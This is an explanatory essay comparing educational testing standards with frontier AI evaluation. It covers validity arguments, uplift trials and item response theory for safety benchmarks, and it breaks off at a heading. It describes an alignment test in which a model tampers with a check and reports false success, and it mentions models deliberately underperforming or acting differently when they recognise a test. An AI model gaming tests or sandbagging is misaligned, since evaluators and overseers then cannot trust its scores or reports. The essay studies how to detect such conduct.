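# What Educational Testing Standards Could Teach Frontier AI Evaluation

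## What are the testing standards, and what are frontier AI evaluations for?

Educational and psychological testing means giving people set questions or tasks and drawing conclusions about them from the results. Schools, employers, licensing boards and clinics act on those conclusions. Since 1954, the American professions that make and use tests have kept a written code for the evidence a test needs before anyone acts on its results. The current version is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (the Standards). Frontier AI evaluation is a much newer field. It is the testing of the most capable AI models, largely by the companies that build them, to find out whether a model could help someone do severe harm or tends to behave in ways its makers did not intend. Companies rely partly on these tests when deciding on safeguards and release, but no comparable code governs the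 tests. How much the Standards could offer AI evaluation depends on how closely an AI model resembles a human test-taker.

Three terms recur in both fields. The *construct* is the characteristic a test is meant to measure, such as reading ability or skill at finding flaws in software. An *item* is one question or task. A *score* is the number or category summarizing performance on the items. For example, a child who correctly answers 34 of 40 questions about short passages has a score of 34. Someone might infer from this score that the child reads well, and much of the Standards concerns when such inferences are justified.

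### The Standards from 1954 to 2014

The testing standards began in 1954, when the American Psychological Association (APA) published *Technical Recommendations for Psychological Tests and Diagnostic Techniques*. In 1955, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the body now called the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) published a counterpart for school achievement tests. A single document replaced both in 1966. The three associations have collaborated on every edition since, according to their *History of the Standards*.

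The code grew a great deal over time. The counts below come from *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Number of standards | Pages | Ranking of the standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 148 | 40 | Essential, very desirable, desirable |
| 1974 | 245 | 76 | Essential, very desirable, desirable |
| 1985 | 180 | 98 | Primary, secondary, conditional |
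| 1999 | 264 | 194 | None |
| 2014 | 240 | 230 | None |

The counts of standards are only roughly comparable, because editions differed in how much they included in one standard. Still, the page count rose almost sixfold while the number of standards rose by about 60%. Part of the difference comes from added explanation, such as the longer background in each chapter of the 1999 edition. The emphasis also changed, starting from documentation and interpretation in the 1966 edition. The 1974 edition addressed bias and cultural sensitivity, and it was the first to mention computer-based testing. The 1985 edition began with validity and reliability and gave more attention to people with disabilities, and the 1999 edition responded to changes in federal education law.

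Each standard is usually a sentence or two of instruction. One in the 1999 edition tells test developers to state clearly how they intend scores to be interpreted and used, and which population the test suits. California's State Personnel Board (2003), in its *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, wrote that the Standards are meant to promote "the sound and ethical use of tests" and to provide a basis for judging testing practice. The governing body of each association formally approved the Standards as best practice for its members, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, and lawyers and policymakers also cite them.

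The 2014 edition of AERA, APA and NCME's *Standards for educational and psychological testing* has three parts. Part I, "Foundations", has a chapter each on validity (whether evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores), reliability or precision (how much scores would vary if the testing were repeated) and fairness. Part II, "Operations", covers test design, scoring, cut scores (the points at which a decision changes, such as from fail to pass), administration, documentation, and the rights and responsibilities of test-takers and test users. Part III applies these standards to four settings: psychological assessment, workplace testing and credentialing, education, and the use of tests to judge programmes and policies.

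In the 2014 revision, the committee gathered the material on fairness from several chapters into one and made fairness a foundation of the standards. The revision also had to address software that had begun to score essays. Vendors regarded their algorithms as proprietary, but the people relying on the scores needed to know enough about the software to evaluate it. NCME describes this tension as one of the major technology issues of the revision, and AI evaluators will recognise it.

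### The revision now under way

Revising the Standards takes years. For the 1999 edition, representatives of the three associations first met in 1991, and the drafting committee first met in November 1993. The committee had 225 advisers from test publishers, advocacy groups, universities, professional bodies and the federal government, and all three associations had to approve the final draft. Education Week's *Testing-Standards Review Likely To Address Technical Issues* (1995) reported that publication was expected in late 1996 or early 1997. The drafts went through three rounds of public comment, and the book came out two years late. The committee for the 2014 edition convened in 2009.

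The current revision began in 2023. NCME surveyed its members that winter, and *Comments Being Accepted for the 2014 Edition of the Standards* (Ellis, 2023) relayed a public call for comments that ran until August. The associations named two co-chairs in February 2024 (AERA, *Co-Chairs of the Joint Committee Leading the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). The full committee of 16, chosen from nearly 200 nominations, followed in June. *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (AERA, 2024) lists affiliations with universities, testing organisations and assessment consultancies, but none with AI developers.

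In April 2026 the committee presented its proposals to members at the council's annual meeting in Los Angeles. The meeting programme, NCME's *Moving Measurement Forward* (2026), lists three joint sessions with AERA on 10 and 11 April, one for each part of the book. AERA described the session on applications as an update on "major changes proposed" to those chapters, with time for members to respond. In the June issue of NCME's *President's Message* (2026), Kadriye Ercikan wrote that the revision "remains on track for public comment in early fall". The August issue of NCME's *President's Message* (2026) still listed the revision as current work and mentioned plans for a webinar on international perspectives on the revised text. But in mid-October, the APA portal that had collected the 2023 comments had a call about a resolution on child maltreatment and no draft of the Standards. The comment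 period had either been delayed or opened elsewhere, and the 2014 edition remains in use.

The next edition of the Standards is likely to cover AI, though probably not as a test-taker. In the 2023 survey, 24 comments asked for coverage of AI and automation, compared with 14 on validity. The respondents had in mind AI that writes items, assembles tests, watches candidates online or scores their answers. Zahner and colleagues received only 69 usable responses from about 1,700 invitations, so the figures are a weak guide to what the profession wants. But the council's new task force on responsible AI also focuses on "AI-integrated assessment", meaning AI as a tool for testing people. Anyone applying the Standards to tests of AI models will therefore have to work by analogy.

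### Who takes the test, who makes it and who uses it

The Standards divide responsibility among roles. The *test-taker* answers the items. The *test developer* designs the test and supplies evidence that it works. The *test user* chooses a test and acts on the scores. When a doctor applies for a licence, the candidate is the test-taker, an examining organisation is the developer, and the licensing board is the user. The 1999 edition, for example, required users to justify any new, unvalidated purpose for a test and to collect new evidence if necessary.

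When an AI laboratory tests its own model, the model is the test-taker and the laboratory fills both of the other roles. Its evaluation staff write the items or take them from a public benchmark (a standardised set of test items for AI models), in which case outside researchers share the developer's role. Its managers then use the scores to decide what happens to the model. The laboratory also built the model and hopes to sell access to it. Human testing has no close equivalent. A school prepares its pupils for an examination and may gain from their results, but it does not usually write the national examination or decide who passes.

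The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends separating the staff who assess a model from the staff who develop it, to make the assessment more objective. The same company would still be responsible for development and assessment, as a university is responsible for teaching and examinations even when separate offices handle them.

### What frontier AI evaluations test

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could cause severe harm or seriously help someone else cause it. The main areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model conducts by itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the fullest general description of how developers conduct these evaluations. Because it is the developers' own account of common practice across companies, it is better evidence of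 how they think such tests should work than of what any one of them did before a particular release.

For biological weapons, evaluators begin with threat modelling, in which they work with specialists to determine how an attack might unfold and what stops most people from carrying one out. If the specialists conclude that a lack of practical laboratory skill stops novices, the evaluators test whether the model can guide novices through laboratory protocols. The Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. If the model cannot give that help, the obstacle remains, and the evaluators conclude that the risk is low even without safeguards, a conclusion that depends on the specialists having identified the obstacle correctly.

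A threat simulation relies less on that judgement. Novices attempt tasks that stand in for a core sequence of steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the evaluators compare their success rates. In a hypothetical study where 20 of 100 people finished without the model and 35 of another 100 finished with it, the model's contribution, or *uplift*, would be 15 percentage points. Such a study is slow and needs many participants, so developers do not run one for every model. The quickest option is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker across the board, testing may stop there. This comparison fails when a model gains a new kind of ability. For example, a model that could newly help with laboratory work through images or video might need a full assessment even if its scores on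 general benchmarks were mediocre.

Developers use the results to make decisions under *frontier safety frameworks*, documents that specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published one. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. A model that falls short of a threshold can proceed without the safeguards that threshold requires. If a model reaches it, some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards or security measures, and others require a second assessment, with the safeguards in place, before the developer decides on deployment. The evaluation works something like a licensing examination, with the threshold as its cut score.

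An *alignment evaluation* tests how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to write a program that passes ten automatic checks, but make the tenth impossible to pass without cheating. The model can report that it failed, or it can tamper with the check and report success. The evaluator repeats the test many times with different programs and wording, and the score is how often the model tampers. The construct is something like the model's honesty about its own work. A capability score cannot measure this, because a model may be able to deceive but seldom do it.

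Developers run alignment evaluations, and government institutes and specialist organisations run some too, as they do with tests of dangerous capabilities. But alignment results are less closely tied to release decisions. The thresholds the Frontier Model Forum describes are for capabilities. Its account does not cover alignment, except to note that some developers assess a model's ability to deceive and to undermine human control, which is itself a capability. A bad alignment result can lead a developer to retrain a model or limit what it may do unsupervised, but in the Forum's account no score fixed in advance triggers that decision.

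### Two differences from human testing

A low score is the welcome result in a dangerous-capability evaluation because it clears the model for release. If a model scores too low on a test of weapons knowledge, nobody involved has an obvious reason to object. Candidates for a medical licence, by contrast, want high scores and will complain if they think their marks are too low, so examiners worry mostly about scores inflated by cheating or leaked questions. Evaluators can easily cause a low score by accident if they write poor prompts or withhold a useful tool. The model may also have refused to answer questions to which it knew the answers, or underperformed on purpose, and the Frontier Model Forum tells developers to check for both. One good performance under fair conditions is strong evidence that a model can do something. To show that it cannot, evaluators have to make a serious attempt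 to draw the ability out, which they call *elicitation*, and then argue that a better attempt would also have failed. People sometimes gain from poor scores in human testing too, as in assessments for disability benefits, but this is the exception.

The other difference is that the developer can alter the test-taker between sittings. People who retake an exam have usually learned something in the meantime, but they are still the same people. Within days, a developer can train a model further, change its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or teach it to refuse certain questions. Some of these changes are what testing is for, since a developer who finds a dangerous capability is supposed to address it and test again. Measurement also benefits because evaluators can keep an exact copy of a model and give it the same test a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts. But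 a score describes one version of a model in one configuration, and the version released to the public may be different. The Forum therefore advises developers to compare models at similar stages of development, and warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early model that has yet to go through its later training.

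## How is a validity argument built, and what would one look like for a dangerous-capability test?

The Standards tie validity to a particular interpretation and use of test scores, so the 2014 edition calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. A school might use one mathematics test to place pupils in an advanced course, to decide who graduates and to judge its teachers. Each use draws a different conclusion from the scores, so evidence that they predict success in the advanced course does not show that they reflect the quality of the teaching.

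One use of a test can also involve several claims. The Standards describe a school district that tests children before kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. If high scorers do better in kindergarten, that supports reading the scores as a measure of readiness. If the district also claims that the policy is best for the children, it needs other evidence, because the low scorers might have gained the most from attending. Similarly, a developer that tests a model's knowledge of virology before releasing the model may measure that knowledge well and still know little about what people could do with the model's help.

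A *validity argument* sets out the claims that lead from a test's scores to a conclusion and gives evidence for each. It also considers rival explanations for the scores, most of which are of two kinds. The test may leave out important parts of its construct (what it is meant to measure), as an anxiety test does if it asks only about physical symptoms. This is called *construct underrepresentation*. Or something outside the construct may affect the scores, as when wordy questions in a mathematics test lower the scores of pupils who are still learning English. This is called *construct-irrelevant variance*.

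### Five sources of evidence

Test theorists used to speak of separate kinds of validity, each with its own methods. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, argued from the 1970s onwards that validity is a single overall judgement about what scores mean and whether they justify an action. He argued that many kinds of evidence could bear on this judgement. The Standards follow Messick and describe five sources of evidence.

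Evidence from *test content* concerns how well the items cover the construct. For a licensing exam, specialists list the main tasks of the occupation and judge whether the items represent them. For a weapons benchmark, they could compare the questions with the attack steps identified by threat modelling.

Evidence on *response processes* concerns how test-takers reach their answers and how markers grade them. The developers of a mathematical reasoning test should check that pupils are not just applying a memorised procedure, and the developers of an essay test should check that neat handwriting does not influence the marks. A benchmark developer would want to know whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it, and whether the grading software responded to the right features of the answer.

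*Internal structure* is the pattern of relationships among the items. If all of them measure one skill, test-takers who do well on some should tend to do well on the others. Researchers can also look at *relations to other variables*. Scores on a multiple-choice reading test should agree closely with other measures of reading (convergent evidence) and less closely with scores on a logic test (discriminant evidence). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Scores may also predict an outcome outside the test, called a criterion, such as later grades. For a weapons benchmark, the obvious criterion is whether people succeed with the model's help, which researchers can observe safely only in a threat simulation.

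The last source is the *consequences* of testing, meaning whether the promised benefits arrive and what else happens. Its place in validity is disputed.

An argument does not have to use all five, but strong evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence for another. An employer who shows that a test predicts supervisors' ratings still has to show that the ratings reflect good work.

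### Kane's chain of inferences

Messick's framework was broad and hard to apply. The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned it into a procedure in which an evaluator first states the interpretation and use of the scores as a chain of inferences, then examines whether each inference holds. The chain usually has four inferences, which the example of the child who answered 34 of 40 reading questions correctly can illustrate.

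*Scoring* leads from the child's answers to the score of 34. *Generalisation* leads from that score to how the child would do on all the similar questions the test might have contained. *Extrapolation* leads from there to how well the child reads outside the test, for instance in a history textbook. *Decision* leads to an action, such as excusing the child from extra reading lessons. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the method, lists typical evidence, such as careful item wording and rater training for scoring, a plan for sampling the domain and a large enough sample for generalisation, and a realistic test setting for extrapolation.

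The conclusion follows only if every inference holds, so a developer cannot make up for doubtful extrapolation by scoring more carefully.

Even some people who use Kane's method criticise it. Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* (2022) calls it the most helpful part of modern validity theory, but warns that a full network of claims, warrants and qualifiers can overwhelm people so much that they never carry out the studies. It adds that neither the Standards nor the best-known theorists explain how to weigh the evidence and reach an overall judgement. This lack of guidance would be a bigger problem for AI developers than for schools. A school test can stay in use for years while evidence accumulates, and Kane expected evaluators to look for support at first and become more sceptical as a programme matured. An AI developer has to decide about each new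 model before release, often using evidence that other people collected on older models.

### Disputes over the meaning of validity

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this definition because heat makes the liquid in it expand. They rejected the idea that validity is a judgement about interpretations. On their view it is a property of the test, and a test can have it before anyone has gathered the evidence. Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, quotes a passage according to which the only thing all measurement has in common is the assumption that some attribute helps cause the result. Kane objected that talk of truth is unconvincing in many testing situations, including most high-stakes ones.

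The causal definition suits a claim about what a model knows, because knowledge of virology is plausibly something in the model that causes correct answers. How much the model helps a novice also depends on who the novice is, what else they can look up and what equipment they have. Someone who agrees with Borsboom and colleagues could therefore accept a benchmark as a valid measure of knowledge and treat the prediction about novices as a separate hypothesis. Separating the two would stop a developer from presenting a knowledge score as a risk score, but the developer would still have to defend the prediction.

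*Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) defends a newer version of the causal view, which separates the validity potential of a procedure from the realised validity of the scores it produces on a given occasion. SIPS's *Validity potential versus realised validity* (2025) makes the same distinction. AI evaluators could use it, because a benchmark may be able to measure virology knowledge but fail to do so in a run where the model refuses half the questions.

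The dispute over whether a test's consequences bear on its validity is older. Messick separated two questions, whether a test is a good measure and whether anyone should use it for the proposed purpose, but held that validation must cover both. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the two concerns are incompatible and that calling both "validity" has held back theory and practice. The Center for Assessment remarks, from a public discussion in which Cizek also took part, argue instead that consequences belong at the centre because people give tests in order to act on the results. The Standards fall between these positions. If an employment test leads a firm to hire fewer people from one group, they count this against validity only when the cause is a fault in the test, such as requiring sophisticated reading for a job that needs little, and otherwise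 treat it as a matter for policy.

An AI developer has to answer both of Messick's questions before releasing a model, whatever they are called. The Standards also let the amount of evidence required vary with the consequences of a mistake, and wrongly clearing a model that can help with weapons could do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard.

### From a virology benchmark to "no meaningful help"

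Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 questions about planning and troubleshooting virology experiments. Specialists answer 60% correctly, and the model answers 35% correctly. The developer concludes that the model would give a novice no meaningful help in making a biological agent, and releases it without extra safeguards. The figures are invented, but clearing a model on benchmark scores alone is the quickest assessment the Frontier Model Forum describes. Kane's method would break this reasoning into four claims.

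| Inference | Claim | Evidence that could support it | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model could answer only 35% of these questions | Specialists check the answer key; staff read a sample of marked answers and count refusals separately | The model refused questions it could answer, or the grading software rejected correct answers |
| Generalisation | It would do about as badly on similar questions, even with better prompts and tools | A sampling plan, a margin of error, reworded questions, serious elicitation | The evaluators did not draw out the model's full ability |
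| Extrapolation | A model with so little knowledge cannot meaningfully help a novice in a laboratory | Trials that compare novices with and without a model | The questions test what specialists find hard and leave out the simpler help a novice needs |
| Decision | The model needs no extra safeguards | A stated threshold for "meaningful", a threat model, an estimate of the cost of error | Help too small to matter for one novice matters across many users, or for someone with some training |

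The developer can check much of the scoring and generalisation in-house. Staff can read the refusals and correct the grading. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between the model and the specialists. Leaked questions, a common worry about benchmarks, would raise the score and make the developer too cautious. It is a more serious problem, and much harder to rule out, if the model underperforms on purpose or behaves differently because it recognises the test.

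Extrapolation is a larger leap. In the benchmark, a specialist has already identified the problem and written a clear question, and the model only has to answer in text. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's advice makes sense and then carry it out by hand, so a high score could overstate the model's usefulness. A low score can understate it, because much of what stops a novice may be elementary, such as where to begin or what a piece of equipment is for, and a model could know all of this while failing most of the specialists' questions. Adding another thousand questions of the same kind would make the score more precise without revealing either error. Extrapolation is therefore the weakest step in the argument, and the most direct way to test it is to watch novices at work.

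### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI tools, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

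Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus commonly used in research.

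Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

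Other measures point to a modest benefit. The AI group had a 68.8% success rate at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a pooled analysis of the tasks, designed after the trial, people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI hindered them, to 2.62 times.

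The trial therefore does not establish that the models gave "no meaningful help". Whether its results could support that claim depends on how large an increase in the success rate counts as meaningful. The results do not rule out a doubling, but they are fairly good evidence that these models fell short of a fivefold increase on tasks like these.

The trial does show that benchmark scores and practical help are only loosely connected. Leading models already outscored experts on biology benchmarks, yet access to them did not noticeably raise the completion rate. The records suggest some reasons. The models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

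This is mixed news for the developer in the example, whose model scored badly. If strong models helped only modestly, a weaker one would presumably help less. But some of the help was in starting tasks and getting further through the steps, and a benchmark of specialists' questions provides little evidence about either.

The result also goes out of date quickly. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and developers have since released much stronger models. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. A developer could copy the trial's design to test a current model, but could not cite the 2025 result to clear that model.

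### How often AI benchmarks come with a validity argument

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark developers justify their tests. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, most of them from 2018 to 2024. Keyword searches, an AI screening step and manual checks reduced these to 445 articles that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine specialists then reviewed those articles.

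Most articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended thing, and an article counted even if it only suggested that its design better captured what users want. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The most relevant figure for extrapolation is the 31.2% of articles that compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately well. The sample also misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which may matter for decisions about frontier models.

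People can draw unsound conclusions from a sound benchmark, as with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but they are less comfortable when people read the scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators start from the claim and ask what evidence it needs. It distinguishes a *criterion*, which evaluators can observe directly, from a *construct*, which they cannot. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, evaluators can reasonably expect it to solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but they have much less reason to claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the stronger the evidence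 must be. The framework covers five forms of validity: content, criterion, construct, external (whether results hold in other settings) and consequential. These overlap with the five sources in the Standards, although the framework keeps the forms of validity separate, whereas Messick combined them.

This approach lets evaluators keep an imperfect benchmark by narrowing the claim. The virology score in the example is good evidence that the model answers specialists' questions less accurately than specialists do. The developer could safely publish that conclusion, and it would then be clear that the statement about novices needs other support.

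Safety benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% covered only risks that their developers had defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate, which treats a minor lapse and a catastrophic one alike. The paper describes a chain of proxies in which a broad idea such as safety becomes a set of prompts, the prompts produce outputs, and the outputs become a number, so halving the number does not necessarily halve the harm.

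Yu and colleagues also work through an example of translating a score into an outcome. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time when users tried to trick it into infringing copyright. They multiply this rate by estimates of how common such attempts are (about 1% of queries), how often an infringement leads to legal action (0.2%), how many queries a medium-sized platform receives (3.6 million a year) and the typical damages (about $32,000). The result is an expected liability of around $10,000 a year, which they offer only as an illustration of scale. Four of the five figures come from outside the benchmark, and an error in any one of them changes the result proportionally.

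### Validity arguments and safety cases

Safety engineers have their own form of structured argument, the *safety case*, which sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases to satisfy regulators, and some AI researchers want developers to do the same for frontier models.

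Like Kane's method, a safety case divides a large claim into smaller ones that people can check. But a validity argument starts with test scores and works towards a decision, while a safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe enough and works back to whatever evidence might support it. Test scores may be a small part of that evidence. The developer in the example could argue that the model's safeguards would stop a novice from obtaining dangerous knowledge, instead of trying to show that the model lacks it. The developer would then need to test the safeguards, and each test would need a validity argument.

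Safety engineering also deals more directly with the size of a risk. Engineers can set a target for the acceptable probability of dangerous failure, but Yu and colleagues found that AI safety benchmarks rarely produce an estimate to compare with such a target. They suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as the lowest plausible rate in real use and adding a safety margin for whatever the test missed, much as engineers build a structure to carry more than its expected load.

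AI evaluators could borrow educational testing's habit of writing down the strongest rival explanation beside each claim. People who write safety cases start from the conclusion they want and, at an AI company, may also have a product to launch. If the developer in the example had to write "novices may need only simple help" next to the 35% score, a reviewer could ask for a laboratory trial or safeguards before accepting the case.

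## Does a safety benchmark measure one thing?

A developer that reports a single safety score implies that all the questions behind the score measure one characteristic. In a validity argument, this is a claim about internal structure, and safety benchmarks give particular reason to doubt it. Some give credit when a model refuses a harmful request, and others when it answers a harmless request that sounds harmful. A model that refuses almost everything would score high on the harmful requests and low on the harmless ones, and its average would hide the difference.

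Researchers can use *item response theory* to test whether a safety benchmark measures one thing. This family of statistical models uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together.

### The two-parameter model

The version most relevant here gives the probability P that a test-taker gets an item right:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

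Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, usually set so that the average test-taker is at 0. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

On an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a test-taker at θ = 1 has about an 82% chance of success, and one at θ = −1 has about 18%. If a were only 0.5, the chances would be about 62% and 38%, and the item would distinguish the two much less well.

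An item's *information*, a²P(1 − P), is how much an answer to it narrows the estimate of θ. It is highest when the probability of success, P, is 50%, and it grows with the square of the discrimination, a.

| Ability (θ) | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 0.34 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 |

A right answer from the test-taker at θ = 3 provides almost no information, because it was expected. Information adds up across items if success on one item does not predict success on another among test-takers of equal ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this condition can fail even for a model with no memory of earlier questions, because two items may both depend on the same additional skill. Ten such items then provide less information than the sum suggests.

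In a safety benchmark, the "correct" answer is whichever response earns credit, often a refusal. θ therefore describes a tendency to give such responses, although researchers still call it ability.

The method can also expose faulty questions. If weak models pass a question that strong ones fail, the answer key may be wrong. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that such checks on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, found errors in about 8.8% of the questions. On one of them, the marking software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Without the faulty questions, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among 11 models.

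That roadmap is part of a wider Stanford University programme that includes a course and a textbook on AI measurement. The textbook's last chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, reports that these models fit AI benchmark data well. It attributes this to the form of the data, which are right and wrong answers to items of varying difficulty, no matter who takes the test. But a good fit does not show what θ represents, and the chapter calls validity "the hard part".

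### Eight benchmarks and at least two traits

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the two-parameter model to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items. It is the largest analysis of its kind. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers collected one response per item from each available model and scored it by the benchmark's own method.

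They then estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark and looked for a few underlying traits, or factors, that could explain why the eight estimates rise and fall together. This step used the 134 models with a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variation among models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones |
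| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Related to refusal strictness (0.65), but without the same trade-off |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two are close to interchangeable. Both correlate at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. A model can therefore raise its average by refusing more. Suppose a developer makes a model stricter, and it gains 10 points on each of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB but loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average over the four rises by five points, although the model has only become more reluctant to answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report distinct traits separately and justify the weights in any combined score.

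The evidence that the benchmarks measure more than one trait is stronger than the evidence that they measure exactly three. Some statistical criteria favoured three factors and others two, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The factor names are also provisional. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, yet it falls under truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers scored by matching strings of text, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect a shared scoring method, which would be construct-irrelevant variance. The trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests does not depend on the third factor, and it appeared even when the researchers fitted only one factor.

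The shape of the curve is also a problem, because in the two-parameter model a higher θ always means more success. This suits mathematical skill but not caution, since an AI model can be too strict as well as too lax. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses a "bi-logistic" model for such tendencies, in which each item has a lower and an upper limit and success is likely only between them. For example, a question about safe doses of a common medicine might call for little caution, and a request for instructions to make a nerve agent might call for a lot. An AI model that refused both would fail the first item.

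Separate scores can also reveal changes that an average hides. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers shifted models' behaviour by known amounts. The change was concentrated in particular dimensions, so a single overall score would have missed it.

### Ten questions instead of hundreds

Once researchers know the difficulty and discrimination of each item, they can choose questions to suit the test-taker. In *computerised adaptive testing*, software picks the question that is most informative at the current estimate of θ, marks the answer and revises the estimate. It repeats this until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. The GRE and GMAT, which American universities use for graduate admissions, have worked this way for years. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* notes that, to test AI models this way, someone must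 first run the items on a pilot group of models to estimate each item's difficulty.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on models they had not used to estimate the item parameters. About ten adaptively chosen items gave score estimates on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The adaptive tests used 97–99% fewer questions than the full benchmarks, and their rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-benchmark rankings. The advantage over random selection faded as tests grew longer. With 50 items, random selection recovered scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

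Adaptive testing also shortens some benchmarks more than others. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tried it on six safety benchmarks, with a target rank correlation of 0.90. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough, whereas six random items reached only 0.73. On HarmBench, random selection worked just as well. On SafetyBench, random selection reached the target with about 556 items, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Adaptive testing works best when a few items discriminate far better than the rest, although in this study that did not fully predict where it would help.

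A short test of this kind is useful during training, when a developer may want to check a model every day. But both studies measured success by agreement with the full benchmark, so a short test has the same flaws as the full one.

Adaptive testing also favours items on which models differ, and these may not be the items that matter most for safety. If every current model refuses a request for help with a weapon, the request doesn't help rank them, and researchers usually drop it before fitting the statistical model. But the next model might comply, and that one failure could matter more than any change in rank. A developer therefore still needs to run the full benchmark, or a set of items chosen for severity, before release.

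### Answers that do not fit the score

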